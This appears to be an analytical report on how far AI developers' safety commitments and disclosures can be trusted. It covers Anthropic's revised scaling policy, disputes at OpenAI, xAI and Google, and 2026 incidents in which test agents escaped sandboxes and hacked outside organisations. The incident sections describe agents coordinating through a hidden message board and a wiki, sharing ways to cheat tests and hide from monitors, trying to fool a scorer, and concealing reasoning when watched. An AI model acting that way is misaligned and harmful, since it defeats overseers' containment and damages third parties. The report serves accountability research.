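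The pledge had an escape clause. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, of October 2024, widened the exception greatly. Anthropic could now lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, reasoning that doing so would add little to the total risk. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Few people seem to have noticed that this nearly reversed the previous year's footnote.

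Smaller revisions went in the same direction. Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists four ways the company had fallen short of version 1.0 by October 2024. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and in other tests it omitted some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that these lapses posed at most a minimal risk to safety. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing them, since outsiders could hardly have discovered most of them. But part of its remedy for three of the four was to change the policy, and it lengthened the interval between rounds of tests from three months to six.

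In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below, explaining that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels. In May, the month it activated its ASL-3 protections, it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the potential thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. It reasoned that the misuse it feared at that level required large numbers of people to have an unguarded model, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) than from theft by one of a few capable employees. Each change had a reasonable explanation, and the central promise remained, with Anthropic still introducing version 2.2 as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

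### Version 3.0

Anthropic removed that promise on 24 February 2026. In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) credited the old policy with successes: it had pushed the company to build better filters to block help with biological and chemical weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it could not tell clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, yet those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials took so long that stronger models existed by the time they ended.

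Governments had meanwhile moved slowly, and the protections Anthropic had in mind for later levels might be impossible for one company to provide. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Anthropic chose to change the policy openly rather than define the later levels so that they were easy to meet, which it said would have undermined the policy's spirit.

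The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also requires a public roadmap of safety goals and a risk report every three to six months. A promise to delay survives in an appendix, where it depends on competitors. Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment in two situations:

- It has a "highly capable" model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
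- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument of that kind. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic's pledge to pause doesn't cover the case where several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is also when such a pledge would be hardest to keep. Anthropic decides whether the evidence about its competitors is clear enough, and it warns that it will often lack the information. In version 3.1, five weeks later, it added a statement of intent that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances.

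### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky worked with METR on the original idea for these policies in 2023, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite. His defence of version 3.0, which he says represents his own views and not the company's, is more detailed than the announcement and in places more candid.

Karnofsky first argues that it is hard to write good rules for a technology that keeps changing. A rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if it has predicted the future correctly. If it has predicted badly, the commitment makes it harder to do the right thing, and staff who think a rule is senseless will follow its wording but not its purpose. Karnofsky thinks the old rules on jailbreaks worked well because they set an ambitious but achievable target and gave many departments a reason to cooperate. He is less sure about the rules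 on security. They led Anthropic to concentrate on a few prominent measures, such as limits on how fast data could leave its systems, and he worries that it neglected duller work that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

Karnofsky's next premise is that Anthropic could not realistically have met the later requirements in time. Staff generally understood them to include protecting the models' weights from state-backed thieves. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or slowing down about as much. Greenblatt, who is far more critical of the companies' preparations, is about as pessimistic on this point.

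If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its policy would require it to slow down or stop, which would badly hurt the company and, in Karnofsky's view, do little for the public. He says he felt enormous pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, or that safeguards were on track, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

Finally, he argues that a company that pauses alone achieves little, because some rivals are close behind and would treat the pause as an opportunity. A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he expects a long period in which a company can neither show that its models are safe nor convince anyone else that they are dangerous. A company that paused during this period would look alarmist. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some circumstances, and has written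 privately about what those might be, but he has very little confidence that anyone could turn them into a sound rule in advance.

He concludes from this that the pledge did little good and some harm, and that withdrawing it early and on principle was better than doing so at the last moment. He adds that no frontier company would have stopped for long because of such a policy, so admitting this loses little.

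The premise about pressure is the most valuable part of the argument because it is firsthand testimony, but it is also the premise that supports the conclusion least directly. If a heavy penalty tempts a company to misjudge its own models, the company can reduce the penalty, but it can also let someone else make the judgement. Anthropic has moved some way towards this. Version 3.0 requires outside review of risk reports when a model is highly capable and the public version of the report is heavily redacted, and version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request a review earlier. But the reviewer only comments on the decision, which Anthropic still makes. Karnofsky says this is because outside review is new, the stakes are high, and suitable reviewers without conflicts of interest are hard to find.

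The claim that a unilateral pause would be futile may well be right, but it is a forecast and hard to test. No developer has tried such a pause, and Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one developer stopped while the others went ahead without strong protections, had not yet arisen.

### Whether the pledge deserved belief

Critics of the change replied that people had relied on the pledge. Some had taken jobs at Anthropic, defended it in public or supported its approach to regulation partly because they believed it would stop if it had to. Critics also pointed out that employees had described the policy as binding, and the company's own 2023 statements support this. Karnofsky concedes part of the criticism. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself, and wishes the first version of the policy had not given that impression so strongly.

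Another objection is that when a company withdraws one promise because it has become hard to keep, people have less reason to trust all its later promises. Karnofsky answers that revising the policy was far from easy, since he began pushing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year. He would like people to judge each revision on its merits, without assuming that any loosening is bad. But a promise is useful to outsiders mainly because it settles a question in advance. If the company may reopen the question whenever it has good arguments, outsiders still have to rely on its future judgement, as they would without the promise.

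One commenter had expected the weakening and was more troubled by the treatment of regulation. He saw it as shirking responsibility, because Anthropic cites the political climate as a reason for the change but is also one of the companies that influence that climate. How well it has used that influence is disputed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits the company with bold stands and a relatively strong safety culture, but judges that a leaked bill it had drafted was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

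Anthropic may have been right to change its policy, and outsiders wrong to have believed the old one. Most of Karnofsky's reasons for the change were available in 2023. METR's original proposal for these policies already discussed the danger that careful developers would slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, and Karnofsky says the lack of sufficient regulation was not recent news by 2026. He also says that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of his. The stronger his argument is, the less reason outsiders had to expect Anthropic to carry out the pledge in the conditions most likely to arise.

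Anthropic did keep part of the policy. It promised to build ASL-3 protections and built them, at what it calls reasonable cost. A reader in 2023 would have been right to expect the company to spend money and effort on safeguards. Expecting it to stop while its rivals carried on meant relying on the most demanding part of the promise, which nobody had tested. Anthropic technically never broke that part, because it withdrew the promise before the condition for stopping came about, using a procedure that the policy had always contained.

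### The threshold in November 2026

One threshold in the new policy concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects AI progress at twice the normal rate for reasons that plausibly include automation. It revised this definition in April and again in July. Since July, it has had to compare the pace of progress with both the pace it would expect without much help from AI and the fastest extended progress it had seen without such help. Anthropic said it wanted to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement and had found this hard to put into a rule.

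Anthropic's view changed quickly across three versions of the filings for its share sale, which Zinner (2026) compared in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened to it. On 10 November, it wrote that it had now met the threshold, based on its general pace and its expectations of later models, not on anything it had seen in current models. The day before, it had published a system card in which it judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model had not met the threshold. Zinner points out that both judgements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the research is heading.

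Outsiders have little means of checking the November determination. When METR judged that the mid-July models had plausibly crossed the threshold, it calculated from Anthropic's private risk report that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, just short of a doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. METR could at least examine the data behind that disagreement. The November determination rests on forecasts, and Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing some of them. Anthropic's reason is that the forecasts could help other developers go faster.

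The episode fits Karnofsky's account. Eight months after Anthropic reduced the penalty for crossing a threshold, it announced that it had crossed one, based on expectations it could easily have kept to itself. The episode fits the critics' account equally well, since Anthropic met a threshold of this kind less than a year after withdrawing its promise to stop. The definitions have changed too much to tell whether the old policy would have required a pause.

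At this threshold, the new policy calls for a set of plans that include recording all critical AI development inside the company and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Zinner reports that Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications", and that on 12 November he could find no announcement of the determination outside the filing. On 2 December, Anthropic's policy page (2026) still listed the July version as the latest.

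The roadmap has a better record so far. In February Anthropic aimed to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for finding flaws) combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would do so by 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as completed on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties that ran from April to September. By April the company had also achieved two easier goals, one of which was only to launch some research projects. This is early support for Karnofsky's view that a company keeps promises of a manageable size, although Anthropic chose the goals and graded its own results.

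None of these goals commits Anthropic to stop, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, regards stopping as important. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers will withhold it at signs of trouble, whether by choice or because they have to.

### Disputes at OpenAI, xAI and Google

In July 2023 OpenAI made an unusually specific promise to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new team working on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. In May 2024 Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to this and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that it had sometimes struggled to get computing power.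 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that Leike was right that the company had a lot more to do and that it was committed to doing it, but he did not say how much computing power the team had received.

Although the pledge named a percentage, outsiders couldn't check it because they could see neither OpenAI's total compute nor the team's allocation. The pledge would also have taken a shrinking share of OpenAI's compute, because the company had based the amount on what it owned or had ordered in 2023 and its total was growing fast. If Kahn's sources were right, OpenAI failed to keep a promise that required a far smaller sacrifice than a pause would.

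In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against the model itself acting against its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI answered that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards for models that combined high cyber ability with the ability to work alone over long periods. It judged that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that autonomy. California had by then begun to require developers to follow their published frameworks, and OpenAI was confident that it had complied with the law.

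OpenAI's staff may have always intended this reading, but the company gave it after the model had reached the level, when the stricter interpretation would have been expensive. A company that writes a rule, interprets it and decides whether the facts satisfy it can be sincere at every step and still never be constrained by the rule.

xAI avoided this problem by putting a number on its promise. In its framework of August 2025 it undertook to keep its models' rate of dishonesty below one in two on MASK, a test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The company reported a rate of 43 per cent for its model Grok 4 in the same month. xAI's reason for using the test was that deception is one of the traits that could lead to people losing control of an AI system. Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes the blog AI Lab Watch, objected that the test had very little to do with that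 danger. The limit also demanded little, since a model could lie in almost half of the test's cases and remain within it, and Grok 4 already did. A precise promise is easier to check than a vague one, but it isn't necessarily harder to keep.

Google's case concerns when a company has to test again. Deep Think is a mode in which Google's Gemini models spend much longer on a question, which can make them more capable. When Google upgraded the mode in February 2026, critics asked where the safety results for the upgraded version were. Google's evaluation of Gemini 3.1 Pro, published later that month, included tests in Deep Think mode. A developer that promises to evaluate its new models has to decide whether a longer-thinking version of an old model counts as new, and that decision can determine whether the public sees any results on the day of release.

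### Promises to the White House

In July 2023, seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. They promised, for example, to have their systems tested before release, to share information about risks, and to protect the weights of unreleased models. Nine more companies joined over the following year.

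In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into a detailed scoring rubric and graded all 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed about their conduct. The average score was 53 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

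These scores are better evidence about accountability than about whether the companies kept their promises. Two years after the companies made the promises, the public could confirm only about half of what the rubric asked for. The companies did not necessarily break the other 47 per cent of their promises, because a company that guarded its weights well and published nothing about it would score zero. Some commitments were also too vague to grade with confidence, and several suited companies that train large models better than companies that build products on top of them. The researchers recommend that companies making public commitments also disclose, in a form that others can verify, how they are meeting them.

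On 29 September 2026, companies made a new set of promises to the Trump administration by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). The president called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and has no penalties, so a company that broke it would risk only a quarrel with the White House and some damage to its reputation. That quarrel could be expensive for a company that sells to the government or needs its permission to export, but the government could overlook a breach by a company it favoured.

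The accord now has deadlines. On 3 December, according to Reuters, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines make these promises much easier to check than most of the 2023 promises, because from January anyone can ask each company who its auditor is. It will be harder to judge how useful the appointments are, since the companies are due to choose their auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready.

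## Whether developers know and tell what is happening in their own systems

A company can keep a promise to contain its models only if it notices when they get out. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed that models under test had broken into other organisations' computers. OpenAI found out only after the victim announced the break-in, and Anthropic found out only after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to check.

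### OpenAI and Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, AI agents broke into part of its systems while OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. OpenAI turns off some safeguards for such tests to measure a model's full ability. It relies on a sealed computing environment, or sandbox, to keep the agents away from the internet and its other systems. A research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the intrusion.

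The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI made of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training left messages for one another in a shared software store and reached the internet without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced the activity to a hacking test; on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
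| 4–5 July | The agents' heavy use of the software store made it crash | Responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the store, shut it down and made fixes |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed | OpenAI had told the store's maker about the flaw the day before |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not know |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data |
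| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to files containing Hugging Face passwords and keys | Hugging Face confirmed that they matched ones it had already replaced |
| 21 July | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible | |

People at OpenAI had seen the message board more than six weeks before the break-in. The responders of 27 June worked out that the agents were using the store to communicate and to get into the network. But according to OpenAI, its incident-response leaders did not know about the message board, or how much the agents' communication mattered, when they dealt with the crash in early July. A leader who said on 7 July that the problem was fixed could therefore have been sincere, even though colleagues knew something that would have changed the answer.

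The decision of 27 June is understandable, because scanning a network is ordinary behaviour in a hacking test and the on-call staff may have thought the test was working as intended. Restarting on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then OpenAI knew that the store it relied on had a serious flaw and that an intruder had controlled it for days. It closed the routes it had found, but the agents reached the internet by another route the next day. OpenAI concedes that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

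The alert that finally led to the discovery was partly luck, because it came from agents attacking OpenAI's own systems, which had no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face might have worked it out anyway, since its investigation had turned up the address of OpenAI's software store.

### How much of OpenAI's account outsiders checked

Hugging Face published its own post-mortem on 29 July. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found it more technical than OpenAI's report, with code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's report included almost no code or system evidence and left out the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Hugging Face's records are a good check on what the agents did there, but they contain nothing about who at OpenAI knew what in June.

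OpenAI also invited three outside researchers, two from METR and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms. OpenAI planned for the researchers to spend two days on its premises, but extended this to six when they raised questions about the data. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. METR took no payment beyond free use of OpenAI's models. But OpenAI set the scope, which excluded the May incidents, the attack on OpenAI's systems, and the company's investigation and remedies. The researchers were also not tasked with confirming the claims in OpenAI's report, which they did not see before publication.

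Within that scope, they reached a different view of why the agents had attacked. OpenAI describes the attack as an attempt to steal the test answers. METR found that the agents had worked out within hours how to produce valid answers, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the automatic scorer into accepting those answers as honestly obtained. The researchers had to rely on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" for much of the reading, so their view is not certain either. Still, the developer and its reviewers studied the same event and disagreed about the motive, which matters to anyone trying to prevent another attack.

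*OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) quotes critics who thought the terms ruled out real independence. One of them, the AI researcher David Krueger, said that groups like METR depend on the company's goodwill for access. METR partly agrees. It writes that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in next time affected its judgement in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions and found OpenAI very forthcoming with answers and data.

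OpenAI's most reassuring claim, made in August, is that the monitoring it installed after the July incident would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Nobody outside the company appears to have tested this. In September, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), OpenAI disclosed that new safeguards had failed to keep its latest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, off the internet, and that a review had found earlier unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and decided not to release Astra. The August claim may well be true of the July incident, but it was a poor guide to how the next model would behave.

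### The warnings from employees

On 29 September the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned top executives, months before the break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The story, which Business Standard republished as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), draws on emails the Times had seen. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees say that OpenAI added no security measures as a result of their warning.

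OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company is committed to security, takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. According to Ifeng's summary of the story, he also said that OpenAI recognised the need to move faster on security and had slowed some of its AI development. These statements answer the employees' specific charge only in general terms. The emails are good evidence that the employees gave the warning and that executives understood it, but the claim that nothing changed rests on the two employees' word.

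These two employees had warned of the specific weakness that later mattered, though large companies receive many warnings and newspapers seldom report the ones that came to nothing. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that it had historically concentrated its monitoring of models' reasoning on agents writing code for its staff rather than on research tests.

AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with the matter who said that staff had raised security concerns before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. In July 2026 the security firm Hacktron told OpenAI that it had found a way into the company's systems. OpenAI at first questioned Hacktron's methods, and OpenAI's head of information security wrote dismissively about how far the researchers had gone. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid Hacktron $6,500. It is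 hard to tell from such episodes whether OpenAI handles bad news worse than its rivals do, because reporters have looked at OpenAI much more closely.

### What an outsider could have known in June

Developers' published documents would have been little help, because a system card describes a model as customers will use it, and these agents were running without the customer safeguards. OpenAI says those safeguards would have flagged most of the dangerous actions, and that in one later experiment its ChatGPT set-up cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. If so, an assurance about ChatGPT could have been accurate throughout July even though Hugging Face could have learned nothing from it about the danger it was in.

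Outsiders could have learned from high scores in hacking tests what the agents could do if they escaped, but running those tests was the dangerous activity. A safety case usually assumes that the developer can collect its test results safely. Here somebody needed to argue separately that the sandbox was secure, and before July OpenAI would have based any such argument on a mistaken understanding of the threat. OpenAI writes that it had balanced security against usefulness according to its understanding at the time.

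Two public documents did point to the general risk. METR's report on four companies, including OpenAI, had found small rogue deployments plausible. In April, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview described the model escaping a sandbox after a researcher told it to try. The model then published details of its escape online, according to Tech Newsday's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos model escapes test sandbox during testing* (2026). A careful reader of both documents would have worried about every frontier developer's sandboxes, but would not have learned that OpenAI's was the one that leaked.

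An outsider could have learned that only from OpenAI's incident records or a private conversation with the people who had seen the message board. Asking OpenAI the simpler question of which of its agents nobody monitored in real time might have been nearly as useful. OpenAI could have answered truthfully in June, and the answer would have been alarming.

### Anthropic, Meta and the limits of looking

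On 23 July, after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests. By the next day it had found three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, and believed this itself. A misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment, had left the connection open.

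Anthropic stresses that Claude, unlike the models in OpenAI's case, did not have to break out of anything. That is a fair distinction between the models, but the comparison is less flattering to Anthropic on how well each company knew its own systems. OpenAI's sandbox had flaws that its makers had not yet discovered, whereas Anthropic and its partner could have found the problem in their setup by checking whether the machines were connected to the internet. The two victims that Anthropic could reach by 30 July had not noticed the intrusions either.

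Anthropic's first search was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR to review, the company found a batch it had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports no further cases as serious as those four. Anthropic had described its July account as its current understanding, so it had not misled anyone. But its count of three was wrong, and it corrected the count because it was preparing to show the transcripts to an outside reviewer.

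Anthropic also changed its diagnosis of the incidents. On 30 July it thought they were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. By 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it attributed them to both. It now thought the models had explained away evidence that their targets were real and had been reckless in pursuing a narrow goal. It also admitted that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence.

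In April, Anthropic had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. It had also frozen changes to its training environments for about a month, and it flagged more than a tenth of them for faults. The effort was apparently sincere, but it overlooked tests run by outside partners, where the trouble was. Anthropic disclosed other embarrassing facts in the same document, including that it had accidentally trained on the models' chains of thought in some runs.

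Anthropic asked METR to investigate and in July described terms that included all the transcripts and some access to the models. Anthropic had signed an agreement by 9 September. As described, this access is broader than what OpenAI allowed, though Anthropic had more time to arrange it and was dealing with four contained incidents rather than an ongoing emergency.

Much less is public about Meta. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports only that Meta, like Anthropic, said its models had hacked real systems during testing before release. Ifeng reports that Google has disclosed similar events. Because four developers have reported such events, the problem can't be attributed to OpenAI's character alone. But Ifeng also reports that OpenAI's models account for the most known cases, about a dozen. OpenAI may have had more incidents, or it and its critics may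 have looked harder for them.

### What OpenAI did not volunteer

During the spring, OpenAI's agents also took over a little-used German programming wiki. They made more than 15,000 edits over about two months, sharing tips on how to cheat in tests and hide from human monitors, according to independent researchers whom Nolan cites. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone, which doesn't fully address the employees' claim about executives.

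OpenAI said it stayed silent about the wiki incident because it resembled others the company had already disclosed, and because the industry has no standard for which incidents to report. The industry does lack such a standard. No American law required disclosure, and OpenAI promised to publish a reporting framework. It had also told the European Commission, which would not say when. But two members of Congress had asked OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in whether it knew of similar cases, and one of them, Pat Ryan, says it refused to answer. The other, Greg Casar, complained in a letter that OpenAI had not released the logs he asked for (Representative Casar's office, 2026). Whatever the general standard should be, it seems wrong for a developer to stay silent when a legislator asks it directly.

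In a similar earlier case, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems. The company told its staff in April 2023 but did not tell the public or the police, Fortune (2024) reported after the New York Times revealed the breach. OpenAI did not think the hacker had links to a foreign government.

Former employees can tell outsiders what a company leaves out, but for years OpenAI's contracts discouraged them from talking. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that departing staff had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, and could not reveal that the promise existed. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned, which could be worth millions of dollars. Sam Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's earned equity. He also said he had not known about the provision, but should have, and was embarrassed by it.

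Piper then published company documents that made Altman's statement harder to accept. He had signed papers in 2023 that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' equity, and another executive, Jason Kwon, had signed a letter to a departing employee that spelled out the condition. Executives do sign documents they haven't read, so Altman's signature doesn't prove that his statement was false. Either he was not candid or he did not know what his company was threatening its staff with, and either would give an outsider reason to worry about relying on his word. OpenAI soon told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from the promise. Until then, the fact that few former employees criticised OpenAI's safety work was very weak evidence that the work was good.

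*Musk v. OpenAI*, in which Elon Musk accuses the company's leaders of betraying the non-profit mission he helped fund, has made further private material public. In a deposition in October 2025, OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, confirmed that before the board dismissed Altman in 2023, he had written a memo accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying. He also acknowledged that some of what he had believed was second-hand. His testimony establishes that a senior colleague made the accusation, but not that it was true.

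The court file also contains private notes from 2017 by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. He worried that professing commitment to the non-profit would prove to be a lie if the founders changed its structure a few months later. OpenAI says that Musk's side took the notes out of context. They are stronger evidence than an accusation because Brockman was writing about himself, but they record his deliberations, not what he then told Musk. O'Neill advises judging honesty in the matter at hand, so these notes about corporate structure should count for something when Brockman gives an assurance about safety, but for less than his record on safety.

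The latest dispute is about who may talk to outside experts. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers around the beginning of October 2026 over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigation. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they acted within the working norms of the time and that their former colleagues are now afraid to speak. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), OpenAI says the three committed a "significant breach of trust" and denies dismissing them for raising safety concerns. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the researchers shared. If their former colleagues are afraid, the next reviewer will find it harder to get frank answers,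 whoever was right about the dismissals.

### Whether owning up afterwards shows candour beforehand

A disclosure is better evidence of candour when the company could have kept the matter secret. By that measure, OpenAI's announcement of 21 July is only weak evidence. OpenAI made it within about a day of finding the connection, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives the company some credit for speed in *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace*. But he also points out that Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the authorities. Trying to hide it would have been reckless as well as dishonest.

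The August report deserves more credit. It disclosed that staff had seen the message board in May and that somebody had decided on 27 June to let the test continue. Outsiders could not easily have found out either fact, and OpenAI published both while state attorneys general were asking it to preserve its documents. But outsiders were still adding information a month later. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* notes that independent researchers produced a technical reconstruction of the attack on 25 September, which OpenAI called consistent with activity it was already investigating.

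Anthropic's July disclosure is even stronger evidence, because the victims it had reached did not know that anything had happened. Anthropic was still under some pressure to disclose because Irregular knew too, and an admission is less damaging in the week after a rival has made a worse one. When OpenAI had the same choice over the German wiki, it kept quiet until a news agency found out.

Outsiders need candour most before anything has gone wrong, and developers have sometimes shown it. Anthropic reported the Mythos Preview escape three months before the Hugging Face break-in. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" than earlier ones and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it knew it was being watched. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) quoted the admission in a critical letter to the company six days later. Altman had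 also told a journalist that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as Mowshowitz records. Such statements help critics and could reduce sales, so they are better evidence of candour than an apology to a victim who already knows what happened. But they are rather general. A customer or regulator reading about Astra in September would have learned that it was harder to monitor, but not how much OpenAI's own safety depended on that monitoring.

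A company can disclose only what it has found out. Anthropic's fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. METR reviewed Opus 4.6 favourably in March, and its confidence rested partly on the model's clean record in public use. The January break-in happened in a test with safeguards off, so it might not have changed METR's conclusion. But nobody at either organisation knew about it until August, so Anthropic could not have disclosed it for METR to consider.

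## When the builder was trusted in aviation, spaceflight and defence

Most of what outsiders know about the AI incidents of summer 2026 comes from the companies or from reviewers they let in. After a fatal accident in aviation, spaceflight or defence, official investigators can usually read the builder's records and question its staff. The inquiries into the Boeing 737 MAX, the Space Shuttle Challenger and a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, therefore explain in unusual detail why people accepted an assurance that a machine was safe. They show how such trust fails but not how often it does, because governments seldom hold inquiries into machines that worked.

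### Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 and March 2019, two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within minutes of take-off, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had certified the model in March 2017, but Boeing employees had done much of the certification work. Under a long-standing programme, the FAA lets selected employees of a manufacturer approve parts of a design on its behalf and under its supervision.

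The FAA asked an international panel of aviation experts, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, to examine what had happened. Most aviation authorities delegate, because manufacturers have expertise that regulators lack. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), accepted that even extensive delegation could be safe if the regulator stayed closely involved. But in this case the supervising office was short of staff, and some of its engineers had little experience of key technical features of the aircraft.

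The most important feature was MCAS, software that automatically pushed the nose down in certain conditions. Boeing added it because the MAX's larger engines had changed how the aircraft handled. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. If that sensor gave a false reading, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. On the first flight that crashed, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times.

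MCAS began as a fairly mild system for high-speed manoeuvres. Boeing later extended it to low speeds and made it much more aggressive, without updating all the certification documents. During certification, a reference to MCAS was removed from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training did not fully understand the system. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), Boeing had planned since 2013 to describe MCAS as part of an older system to avoid closer scrutiny and extra training. One of the employees acting for the FAA agreed with the plan.

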